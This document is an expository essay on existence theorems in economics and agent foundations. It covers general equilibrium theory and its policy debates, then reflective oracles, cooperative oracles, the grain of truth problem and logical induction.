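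The best-known application was political. In 1968 Friedman defined the natural rate of unemployment as the level "ground out by the Walrasian system of general equilibrium equations", once those equations include real-world market imperfections. He argued that unemployment would return to this rate in the long run. Hahn and Robert Neild replied in *The Times* in 1980 that, in the previous decade, mathematical economists had shown the equations couldn't be expected to produce full employment even without imperfections. Expecting this with imperfections, they wrote, was even more far-fetched (Backhouse 2020, *Economic theory in an imperfect world*).

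In 1981, when Margaret Thatcher's government tightened its budget despite high and rising unemployment, Hahn and Neild drafted a letter of protest that 364 economists signed. It said that neither economic theory nor evidence supported the government's belief that reducing demand would control inflation and lead to an automatic recovery. It also predicted that the policy would deepen the depression. General equilibrium theory supported the first claim but not the prediction, because failing to prove that an economy will recover doesn't show that it won't. Many people think events proved the signatories wrong, but Backhouse, who signed the letter, thinks there is a strong case that they were right.

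### Testing the defence on a pound of butter

Hahn especially liked to criticise the assumption of complete markets, including futures markets, in which people agree today on a price for later delivery. In Prague, he gave the example of butter, which people in Arrow and Debreu's model can buy in September 1991 for delivery in Prague a year later, on condition that the weather is cold then. In reality, people mostly can't do this, so they have to guess future prices, and a description of the economy is incomplete unless it includes their guesses.

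Suppose farmers decide each spring how much butter to make for the autumn. The number of units they make equals the price they expect, and the autumn price is 10 minus that number. If they all expect a price of 5, they make 5 units and sell them at 5, so an equilibrium exists.

With a futures market, a price of 7 in the spring would lead farmers to offer 7 units of butter while buyers wanted only 3, and everyone could see the mismatch before anyone made any butter. Without a futures market, farmers who expect last year's price of 7 to continue make 7 units and have to sell them at a price of 3. The next year they expect 3, make 3 units and sell them at 7, and the cycle repeats forever. If they instead expect the average of all past prices, they make 5 units after one bad year and stay in equilibrium from then on.

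Many macroeconomists fill the gap left by missing futures markets by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people correctly predict the price that will clear each future market, apart from unforeseeable shocks. They argue that people will learn from their mistakes. Hahn replied that this happens in some models but not others, as with the two groups of farmers. Economists lack a good theory of learning, people have to learn from prices that other people's mistakes have distorted, and there may be more than one market-clearing price to learn.

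The example also shows a weakness in the defence. The existence theorem gives sufficient conditions for markets to coordinate people's plans, not necessary ones, though Hahn's admirers might say that it states exactly what would have to be true. Two wine drinkers can have an equilibrium without convex preferences, and farmers who average past prices can manage without a futures market. So if an assumption is false, an argument for markets that relies on it is incomplete, but its conclusion may still be true. Showing that missing markets do harm requires a further result, such as the theorem that equilibria are typically inefficient when some markets for risk are missing.

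The theorem also doesn't cover cases where its assumptions are only nearly true. Backhouse reports that Hahn's arguments failed to undermine the Chicago view that real economies were close enough to perfect competition for the model to be a good approximation. Economists already held strong beliefs on this. When the economist Richard Quandt tested whether markets were in equilibrium, Americans commonly said the tests were silly because everyone knows that prices clear markets, while Europeans said there was nothing to test because everyone knows that they never do.

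Hahn and Robert Solow used a better method in *A Critical Essay on Modern Macroeconomic Theory* (1995). They took the kind of model they were criticising and made its assumptions more realistic one at a time, for example by letting wages adjust slowly or giving firms some monopoly power. Backhouse writes that the model's optimistic policy conclusions disappeared when they did this. This is stronger evidence than a list of unrealistic assumptions, which could be written for any model. Hahn and Solow showed which assumptions the conclusions depended on.

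### Why the theory stayed in use

One reason is that textbooks needed it. In *The Theorems of Welfare Economics*, Blaug lists many books that present the first welfare theorem as a formal version of Adam Smith's "invisible hand", the idea that people pursuing their own interests in a free market also serve the public interest. The list includes the textbook by Mas-Colell and colleagues and even the one Hahn wrote with Arrow in 1971. But the Institute for New Economic Thinking points out that one can also read the welfare theorems the way Hahn did, as showing how strict the conditions are for markets to deliver the results people want.

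Economists also use computable general equilibrium models to estimate how a policy in one market affects all the others, especially in trade, public finance and environmental economics. A modeller chooses demand and production functions, sets their parameters so that a recent year's data form an equilibrium, changes a tax or tariff, and solves by computer for the new equilibrium prices. These models supply the numbers McCloskey asked for. However, anyone who treats the difference between the old and new equilibria as the effect of the policy assumes that the economy would move from one to the other.

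Comparing equilibria can give badly wrong predictions. Suppose Ann and Ben's market is at a bean price of 1, and a visitor arrives who will sell 0.2 kilos of beans at any price and spend the money on rice. The nearest new equilibrium price is about 1.17, which suggests that extra beans make beans more expensive. But at a price of 1 there is now a surplus of beans, so under tâtonnement the price would fall to about 0.29.

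Paul Samuelson had hoped to avoid such mistakes with the "correspondence principle", which uses the assumption that an equilibrium is stable to work out how it responds to change. This works with two goods, because assuming stability rules out the equilibrium at 1. Arrow and Hahn, quoted by Hands, explain that the principle fails in general because the conditions that let economists predict how equilibria respond are sufficient for stability but not necessary, so an equilibrium can be stable without meeting them.

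Applied modellers therefore often rely on stability without saying so. Whether they also rely on uniqueness depends on how they build the model. Treating all consumers as a single household guarantees a unique equilibrium in the basic model without taxes or increasing returns, but only by ignoring the differences between people that can produce several equilibria. Computing the new equilibrium prices doesn't show that a market would reach them, because the computer uses every demand function at once, which no market participant can do.

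Macroeconomists made similar assumptions more openly. From the 1970s, Robert Lucas and others tried to give macroeconomics "microfoundations" by deriving the behaviour of the whole economy from individual choices. Many of their models had one representative consumer and markets that always clear, so they needed no account of how prices reach equilibrium. Lucas called the idea that an economy in equilibrium is "at rest" "simply an anachronism" (quoted in Hands). Kirman (2010), in *Walras' Unfortunate Legacy*, argues that the same view of equilibrium, as a state rather than the result of a process, underlies modern dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models.

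Lucas and Thomas Sargent used Sonnenschein's work to support this approach in 1978. They suggested that almost any data could come from some economy in equilibrium, so the claim that an economy is in equilibrium has no content, and it is meaningless to call a series of data a disequilibrium. Kirman saw the same results as a reason to give up on the theory. Uneasy Money's *Lucas and Sargent on Optimization and Equilibrium in Macroeconomics* objects that market clearing is the outcome of a process, so economists can't assume it the way they might assume that individuals make the best choices they can. Brown and Matzkin's later work also counts against Lucas and Sargent, at least where data on individual incomes are available.

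### Why research moved elsewhere

Microeconomists increasingly turned to game theory and laboratory experiments. Others took up market design, writing the rules for auctions or for schemes that match people to jobs or schools. Historians disagree about how much the results of the 1970s caused this shift.

According to Hands, some writers, including Kirman and Rizvi, say that general equilibrium theory declined because of its internal problems with stability and excess demand. Others, including David Colander and John Davis, describe a broader decline of rational choice theory, emphasising its poor empirical record and the rise of behavioural and experimental economics.

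The dates don't fully support either story. If Katzner is right that interest collapsed in the late 1980s, the collapse came about fifteen years after the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem. Game theory and market experiments both began before the theorem, so it may have sped up their growth but can't explain their origin. Switching to game theory also didn't avoid the problem of multiple equilibria, since a game can have several, as Nash pointed out in 1950.

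Some of the new research grew out of attempts to repair the old theory. Hahn ran a project at Cambridge, involving more than twenty economists, on what happens when markets are missing or people know different things. It led to *The Economics of Missing Markets, Information, and Games* (1990), in which Eric Maskin and John Riley wrote about auctions and David Kreps about people's beliefs out of equilibrium. These economists had a positive reason to use game theory, because a bidder in an auction, unlike a buyer who takes prices as given, needs to think about what a seller knows.

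Hands adds an explanation involving Keynesian economics. In the 1940s and 1950s, economists wanted a theory of markets that was compatible with Keynesian unemployment. Slow price adjustment offered such a theory, which made stability a central problem. When Lucas's approach replaced Keynesian macroeconomics in the late 1970s, leading macroeconomists no longer needed a theory of adjustment, just as the results about it were turning out badly. Hands presents this as one cause among several. He also doubts that enough time had passed to write the history of a "fall", since general equilibrium was still an active field and the standard framework in textbooks.

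Critics have drawn much larger lessons from the theorems. Vilks argues that by about 1970 economic theory had refuted the claim that free competition leads to a socially optimal outcome. Politicians still adopted policies based on that claim, Vilks argues, with disastrous effects on the climate and on inequality. The theorems show that the claim isn't true of every economy, but they don't show how often or how badly real markets fail. The political part of the argument has even less to do with the existence theorem. Vilks documents the influence of Friedman and Friedrich Hayek on Thatcher and Ronald Reagan, but also describes the Chicago School as somewhat hostile to the advanced mathematics that Arrow and Debreu used.

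## What do reflective oracles prove about agents that reason about each other?

A consumer in Arrow and Debreu's model needs to know only prices, but agents in a game need to predict one another, and it isn't obvious that they can all do so correctly at once. The best-known existence theorem in agent foundations shows that they could if they all had access to a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle.

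### Two programs that predict each other

Suppose two programs play matching pennies, and each has a copy of the other's source code. The first program could run the second, see which side it picks, and respond. But if the second program uses the same strategy, it starts by running the first, which runs the second again, and neither ever picks a side.

More computing power wouldn't solve this. If both programs are deterministic and predict each other perfectly, no outcome is consistent, because the losing program would have predicted the other's choice and chosen differently. A halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can determine whether any ordinary program will ever stop, doesn't help either, because it can't in general predict programs that use a halting oracle themselves.

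Game theorists avoid the contradiction by letting players randomise. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) object that this approach treats players as special. Game theorists have to list the players one by one, but real players are physical objects, like rocks or clouds. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted agents that reason about a world that happens to contain other agents, so they looked for an oracle that can answer questions about programs that use the same oracle.

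### Questions the oracle answers

A query consists of a program M and a rational number p between 0 and 1. The program can flip coins and query the oracle. The query roughly means "is the probability that M returns 1 greater than p?", and the oracle O answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. O is reflective if it meets the following conditions for every p and every M that is certain to stop and return 0 or 1:

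- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, O answers 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, O answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, O may give either answer or choose at random.

A program can use these answers to find M's probability to any desired precision by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

The third condition lets the oracle give consistent answers even about a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Let L be a program that asks the oracle whether L returns 1 with probability above 1/2, then returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, L returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer 1, and L would never return 1. If 1 − q were below 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer 0, and L would always return 1. Both cases are contradictory,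 so q must be 1/2. If L asks about 0.3 instead of 1/2, the same argument gives q = 0.7, and L returns 1 with probability 0.3.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

L is only one program, and a reflective oracle has to answer questions about every program consistently. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists with an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. Each point in their space is an infinite list of probabilities, which includes the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query and the probability that each program returns 1.

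They then define a map that takes each list to a set of revised lists:

- The revised oracle entry for (M, p) is 1 if the old list puts M's probability above p and 0 if it puts it below p. If the two are equal, the entry can be any number from 0 to 1.
- The revised entry for a program depends on the program's next step. If the program flips a fair coin, the entry is the average of the old entries for the two ways it could continue. If it queries the oracle, the average is weighted by the probability of each answer.

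Each set of revised lists is nonempty and convex, and the map has a closed graph. Some list is therefore one of its own revisions, and its oracle entries describe a reflective oracle. As in Nash's proof, the map could lack a fixed point without randomisation.

Fallenstein and colleagues consider a finite set of queries whose evaluation calls the oracle only on queries in the same set, with a limit on the number of calls. They construct a game whose Nash equilibria give suitable oracle answers to these queries, so any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can find those answers.

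### From the oracle to Nash equilibrium

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let u₀ and u₁ be the utilities they would produce, scaled to between 0 and 1. The agent builds a program E that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, and takes the action that matches the answer. Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75. Then E returns 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. An agent with more actions can compare them in pairs.

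The agents' utilities can depend on what other agents of the same kind do without starting an endless loop, because each agent makes one query and stops. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' probabilities of taking each action form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their queries correctly. In matching pennies, the oracle therefore has to make each agent choose heads half the time.

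In other games, more than one oracle is consistent. One example is the game in which two players get 2 each if they meet at A, 1 each if they meet at B, and nothing otherwise. If both players are agents of this kind and action 1 means going to A, three oracles are consistent.

| Probability that each agent goes to A | Probability that E returns 1 | Expected payoff for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
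| 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

In the first row, E's probability is above 1/2, so the oracle must send both agents to A. In the second it is below 1/2, so the oracle must send both to B. In the third it is exactly 1/2, so the oracle may randomise. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. So if all we know is that agents use a reflective oracle, we can conclude only that they will play some Nash equilibrium, which in a prisoner's dilemma means that both confess.

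The theorem shows that agents can treat each other as ordinary parts of the world and still play an equilibrium. It explains less well why people would reach one. The agents in the table never have to work out whether to expect A or B, because the oracle already fixes the answer for both of them.

### A prediction that makes itself true

The choice between oracles arises even with a single program. Let S be a program that queries the oracle about whether S returns 1 with probability above 1/2, then returns the oracle's answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, S returns 1 with probability q. If q is above 1/2, the oracle must always answer 1, so q = 1. If q is below 1/2, the oracle must always answer 0, so q = 0. The value q = 1/2 is also consistent. The possible values of q are therefore 0, 1/2 and 1, which are also the fixed points in the messaging-app example.

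A bank run works in much the same way. If depositors withdraw their money whenever a trusted forecaster predicts that the bank will fail, and the bank fails whenever they withdraw, then a forecast of either failure or survival would be correct. Requiring the forecaster to be accurate therefore doesn't determine whether the bank survives.

A process for finding the oracle's answer might select one solution, but not necessarily a good one. If we repeatedly move q 1% of the way towards the answer that would be correct given how S currently behaves, q approaches 0 or 1 depending only on which side of 1/2 it starts, as with the share of residents using app A.

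### Attempts to choose a good oracle

An early post, *reflective oracles and superationality*, asked whether agents with an oracle could do better than a Nash equilibrium. In June 2017, Scott Garrabrant proposed a method in *Cooperative Oracles*, joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma cooperates with exactly the probability that the other cooperates. Any probability from 0 to 1 is consistent if both players share it. A cooperative oracle would choose 1, because that is the best of these outcomes for both players.

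The obvious rule, choosing a Pareto optimal oracle, excludes no oracles because the oracle has to serve all programs at once. For every program with a utility function, there is another with the opposite utility function, so any change that helps one program hurts another. A later post in the *Cooperative Oracles* series shows that even one bystander with no moves can cause this problem if its preferences are opposed to those of the players.

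Garrabrant's answer was to consider only the programs a computation depends on. One program depends on another if it queries the oracle about it, directly or through a chain of other programs. The players never query the oracle about the bystander, so the bystander's preferences don't affect the outcome of their game. Garrabrant called this definition of dependence "clunky" because it is based on which queries a program makes, not on how its output varies with other programs.

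A cooperative oracle can also only choose among consistent outcomes, which may all be bad. If both players maximise their own utility, they both defect. If one player matches the other's probability of cooperating, but the other aims to cooperate one percentage point less often than the first, the only consistent outcome is that both always defect.

In other cases the proposal allows too many outcomes. One example in the *Cooperative Oracles* series has a player who always cooperates and another who accepts any outcome in which the first cooperates. Every such outcome is Pareto optimal, because defecting helps the second player and hurts the first, and the proposal doesn't specify which one to choose. Garrabrant hoped that each player could specify what they considered fair and leave the rest to the oracle, but wrote that how to define fairness was "still wide open".

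*Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure that was meant to find a Pareto-optimal equilibrium. It divides the possible combinations of strategies into small cells and judges each cell by the payoffs at its centre. Players repeatedly adjust their strategies to rule out the cells they like least, until only one is left. If another cell's centre is better for one player than the remaining cell's centre, it is worse for another player.

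A reader found a serious flaw in the procedure. Suppose the centre of the last cell gives three players payoffs of 2, 2 and 3, and the centre of another gives them 100, 100 and 2.9999999. The procedure can keep the first cell, because the third player would lose a ten-millionth by switching. But next to the second centre there may be a point with payoffs of 100, 100 and 3, which is much better for two players and no worse for the third, so using smaller cells doesn't guarantee a smaller loss. The post's author replied that it might still be possible to achieve the weaker goal of getting close to a point from which no change would benefit every player by more than a small amount. Garrabrant later commented that he had no plans to return to the subject.

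### Approximating an oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle. Suppose a program could calculate, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to any query. Another program, D, could then calculate the oracle's answer to "does D return 1 with probability above 1/2?" and return the opposite. D flips no coins, so its output is certain, and the oracle must always answer this query correctly. But D returns the opposite of the oracle's answer, so that answer is wrong, which is a contradiction.

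*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that there is a limit-computable reflective oracle. A program can approximate the oracle's answers ever more closely, but nobody can tell how close the current approximation is. Whether a given program ever stops is also limit-computable. We can run the program, guess "no" while it is still running, and change the guess to "yes" if it stops. The guess is eventually right, but we may never know whether a "no" is final.

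Their program builds a table of answers. At stage k, the table covers the first k queries, and each probability is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. The program runs the machines in those queries for up to k steps and rejects the table if its answers contradict the results. If the table passes, the program tries to extend it to another query at higher precision. If no extension passes, it changes an earlier answer.

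The existence theorem guarantees that some sequence of tables passes every check, so the search can always continue. Each table has only finitely many extensions, so the program changes each part of the table only finitely often. However, there are already about 10³⁰ possible tables at stage 10. Which oracle the search finds also depends on the order in which it tries the tables. For S, it could settle on 0, 1/2 or 1.

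### The grain of truth problem

So far, the agents have known how everyone else makes decisions. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players can sometimes learn this. Their players repeat a game forever. Each starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule, and maximises expected payoff. The players' initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they all give positive probability to the strategies that the others actually use. If this condition holds, play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

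It is hard to find a large set of strategies that meets this condition, because a player's best response to its beliefs about the set must also be in the set. Otherwise, the other players won't have considered it.

A small set that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma contains strategies that cooperate until some round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. It also includes the strategy that defects forever only after the other player defects. The best response to any beliefs about which of these strategies the other player uses is also in the set. If we add tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, the best response may fall outside the enlarged set.

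Adding the missing best response doesn't generally solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that adding player 1's best response to the strategies player 2 considers possible changes player 2's beliefs and therefore player 2's best response. We then have to add that response too, which changes player 1's beliefs, and so on. The solution is a set that already contains the best responses to beliefs about it, which is another kind of fixed point.

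Strategies that a program can carry out with a reflective oracle form such a set. It includes every computable strategy. It also includes weighted mixtures of its strategies, which can represent a player's beliefs, and a best response to those beliefs, because a program can query the oracle about which action is better and use its answer to choose when two are equally good. For programs that might never stop, the oracle assigns the missing probability to possible outputs.

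Leike and colleagues found this solution but concentrated on players who don't know the game. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) prove that the solution meets Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. In any computable repeated game, Bayesian players with suitable beliefs about the set eventually come close to playing an ε-Nash equilibrium. They only need to know their own payoffs and see everyone's moves. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round eventually choose heads about half the time, even though a Bayesian player never needs to randomise to maximise expected payoff.

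### How the solution avoids earlier impossibility results

John Nachbar had shown that, in many repeated games, no set of strategies can have four properties at once:

- Players learn to predict each other.
- The set still contains a strategy after simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- For every randomised strategy, the set contains a deterministic one that always picks an action the randomised strategy is reasonably likely to take.
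- Players always have a nearly best response in the set.

The oracle strategies lack the third property. Suppose we list all programs and consider a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about what program t would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the set is program t for some t, so its action in round t is one that the new strategy never takes in that round.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different difficulty. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. If we change the payoffs by small random amounts drawn from a continuous distribution, exact ties have probability zero, so rational players don't randomise. But if neither randomises and each can predict the other, at least one of them could win by switching.

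Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set of strategies is countable, so it can't accommodate arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. The oracle also influences players' beliefs enough to make the two expected payoffs exactly equal. The reply is mathematically valid, but it suggests that the players randomise only because the oracle keeps them indifferent, and real players have no oracle to do this.

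### Learning an unknown game

Bayesian players can fail to reach equilibrium if they don't know what game they are playing, even if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two such players play matching pennies without knowing the rules or that there is another player. The first, who wins if the coins match, repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads. The first player wins two thirds of the rounds but could win them all by always playing heads. The second could win every round by exploiting the first player's pattern. Neither tries anything new, because each started out almost certain that it would never get anything again if it abandoned its routine.

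Thompson sampling makes players explore more. A player picks a hypothesis about its surroundings at random, with probability equal to its current belief in that hypothesis. It acts for a while as if the hypothesis were true, then updates its beliefs and picks again. Leike and colleagues showed that this leads to equilibrium, and Wyeth and colleagues give a more complete proof. For any computable game and any ε > 0, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best response approaches 1. The strategies are limit-computable, and the players don't need to know at the start that anyone else exists.

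This doesn't contradict Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility theorem, which also assumes players don't know each other's payoffs. The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules that depend only on current strategies, whereas these players randomise and remember everything they have seen.

### What convergence requires and guarantees

Every player must use the same oracle. In the meeting game, if one agent uses an oracle that sends everyone to A and the other uses an oracle that sends everyone to B, they miss each other and get nothing. Each oracle is right about the programs that use it but wrong about the other agent. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a "critical" assumption and say it is hard to see how to justify. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

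The theorem for unknown games also doesn't bound how long convergence takes. Meulemans and colleagues cite a bound on a Bayesian's total prediction error over all time, which is proportional to the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the prior probability of the truth. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the bound is proportional to 1,000. That is small for such a low prior, but the errors could come at any time, and an accurate predictor may still not have explored enough to act well. The bound also ignores the time needed to compute each prediction, which limit-computability doesn't restrict.

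The guarantee that an agent plays a best response also doesn't rule out irreversible accidents, because the theorem only covers rewards from the current situation onwards. Suppose an agent, while exploring, presses a button that reduces all its future rewards to zero. Every strategy is then equally good, so whatever the agent does next is a best response.

The players may also behave badly in situations that never arise during play. Leike and colleagues point out that players can't learn about parts of the game they never encounter. One player could therefore deter another with a threat it would have no interest in carrying out. This matters for safety because dangerous situations may be ones that an AI system has rarely or never met.

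The equilibrium may be bad for everyone. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the small set of strategies, the players either cooperate forever or both defect from some round onwards, depending on their initial beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues say it is an open question how far reflective oracles are a unique solution to the grain of truth problem. Different reflective oracles already give different sets of strategies.

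### Agents that predict their own actions

Recent work applies these ideas to agents that are uncertain about their own future behaviour. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to complete part of the theory of Self-AIXI, an idealised agent that evaluates each action by predicting what it will do afterwards, instead of planning every later step. Earlier work assumed that the agent's actual strategy was among those it considered possible. Wyeth and colleagues construct a set of strategies for which this assumption holds.

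Meulemans and colleagues study agents with beliefs about whole "universes" that include the agents themselves, so learning about their own actions can change what they expect from others. Suppose two identical copies of an AI agent play the prisoner's dilemma. In standard game theory, each copy treats the other's choice as fixed and defects. Meulemans's agents would each treat their own choice as evidence of what the other copy will do, and would therefore cooperate.

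The agents don't need to be told that they are similar, because their prior favours universes with short descriptions, and describing two copies of one program takes less information than describing two unrelated programs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under such a prior, an agent always treats its own behaviour as at least somewhat informative about its environment.

This requires a new kind of equilibrium, called a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices are related to those of others. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with a grain of truth converge to an approximate version of this equilibrium. Additional conditions are needed for agents to reach an equilibrium based on how similar they really are. The difference could matter for the two copies, which may both defect in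 every round if they start out believing that their choices are unrelated. A long record of mutual defection would give them no evidence against that belief, since they would expect the same record if their choices were unrelated.

To supply the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues replace the reflective oracle with a "Reflective Universal Inductor", a prediction model that can reason about universes containing agents that use the same model. They see a resemblance to current AI agents built on models that predict both actions and observations. Their main result about the inductor is another existence theorem.

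## What do other existence results in agent foundations deliver?

No program can compute a reflective oracle, and agents need to share one of the many that exist. Other existence theorems in agent foundations deal with similar circularity, and some deliver much more. Useful points of comparison are whether the solution is unique, whether a procedure finds it, how fast the procedure is, and what the solution guarantees.

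### Probabilities that describe themselves

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, the language would contain a sentence that is true exactly when it isn't true. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász avoided this problem by replacing truth with probability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had hosted their workshop, and its announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

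Let P assign a probability to every sentence of a language that has a symbol for P itself. P is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability and gives every provable sentence probability 1. Christiano and colleagues also wanted P to assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own values, so that whenever a < P(φ) < b, P gives probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(φ) < b".

Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 0.5". If P(G) were below 0.5, P would have to assign probability 1 to the claim that it is, which is G itself, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.5, P would have to assign probability 1 to that claim, which contradicts G, so P(G) would be 0. P(G) must therefore be 0.5. P then assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(G) is between 0.499 and 0.501, but only 0.5 to the claim that P(G) is below 0.5. So P describes its own probabilities to within any margin of error, but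 not exactly.

The existence proof, like the one for reflective oracles, uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. It applies the theorem to a map that sends each coherent P to the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every true statement of the form "P(φ) is strictly between a and b". A fixed point is an assignment that gives probability 1 to every true statement of this form about itself. The strict inequalities give the map a closed graph, because if P(φ) is strictly between a and b, then so is the value that any sufficiently close assignment gives φ. A principle about exact values would not give the map a closed graph, and G shows that no assignment could satisfy it.

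The solution isn't unique. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* considers "truth-teller" sentences, which assert that they are probably true. Let H be the sentence "P(H) is greater than 0.5". The fixed-point argument still works if we apply it only to assignments with P(H) = 1, or only to those with P(H) = 0, so there is a self-describing P of each kind.

No program can compute any of these assignments. A program that could compute a coherent P could also go through all the sentences of arithmetic, accepting each sentence or its negation so that everything accepted so far has positive joint probability. The accepted sentences would form a complete and consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, which Rosser's strengthening of Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

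Other ways of assigning probabilities to arithmetic have similar problems. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that various natural proposals lead to probabilities that can't be defined in arithmetic. The most natural weaker requirements make the probabilities definable but still not computable. *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2018) constructs probabilities for languages with a truth predicate. It measures how often a sentence holds as one repeatedly revises which sentences count as true, but the revisions continue beyond infinitely many steps, so no computer could carry them out.

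### A market in unproved theorems

Logical induction deals with uncertainty about facts that one could work out with enough time, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so anyone certain of the axioms should already be certain of the digit. Logical induction requires probabilities to be coherent only in the limit, not at any particular time, which makes them computable.

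*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Each day, a slow theorem prover publishes more theorems, and traders buy and sell shares at the day's prices. A trader is a program that produces an order for day n in time that grows no faster than some power of n. Its order must depend continuously on prices.

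Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with basic logic and the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay bounded but its possible gains don't. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that pays traders only when a sentence is proved would estimate whether sentences are provable, not whether they are true. Suppose "A or B" is provable, but neither A nor B is. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the theorem prover publishes "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 under every truth assignment consistent with the published theorems, even though neither A nor B will ever be proved.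 If the market counts this value, traders can profit from this repeatedly, which forces the prices of A and B to add up to at least $1 in the long run.

### How a fixed point sets the prices

The market has to set prices that traders can't exploit, but traders' orders depend on those prices. Suppose there is one sentence with price p. One trader orders 3(0.8 − p) shares and another orders 0.4 − p, where a negative order is a sale. Their combined order is 2.8 − 4p. A function adds this combined order to the price and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Its fixed point is p = 0.7, where the first trader buys 0.3 shares and the second sells 0.3.

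If a third trader wants five shares at any price, the combined order is positive at every price up to $1, so the fixed point is p = 1. The traders as a group then pay $1 for shares that can't be worth more than $1. In general, at a fixed point the traders as a group buy only at $1 and sell only at $0, so the group can't make a profit. With many sentences, the same function maps a cube of possible prices to itself, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point.

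The theorem needs continuous orders. Suppose a trader buys one share of the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" if its price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. This trader makes a profit at any price, and the function has no fixed point.

The full algorithm must prevent infinitely many traders from exploiting the market. On day n it uses the first n traders on a list of all possible traders. It scales down each trader's orders to keep that trader's losses within a budget, and gives less weight to traders further down the list so that their total losses are bounded too. It then adds these orders together into one combined trader and searches for prices at which that trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars that day, so its total gains never reach $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, its share of the combined orders would eventually earn over $1 more than the other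 traders could lose, so none can.

Here the existence theorem is useful in practice because it guarantees that the search ends. The algorithm lists all combinations of fractional prices and checks each one against every relevant assignment of true and false. Some combinations near the exact fixed point always pass, so the algorithm eventually finds one.

### What every logical inductor does

Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of their results for every market that meets the criterion, not just for the one their algorithm produces. In this respect, the results resemble the first welfare theorem, which holds for every competitive equilibrium. They include the following:

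- The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept rising above 60 cents and falling below 40, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying low and selling high.
- The limiting prices are coherent probabilities, with 1 for every theorem.
- If a fast program generates an endless list of theorems, one for each day, the price of the day's theorem approaches $1, even if the proofs take far longer to find.
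- If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents.
- If the sentence for day n is "my price on day n is below 80 cents", its price that day approaches 80 cents.

Uniqueness matters less because every logical inductor has these guarantees. But the guarantees concern the long run. If we change a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, it is still a logical inductor, so its prices could be nonsense for the first million days.

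We also can't calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any threshold below $1, such as 99 cents, a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that threshold if the sentence were provable. We could then determine whether any sentence was provable by searching for a proof while checking whether its price was ever at or below a threshold after the computed day. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1, so this check would eventually rule out a proof. No program can determine provability in general, so no program can compute these days.

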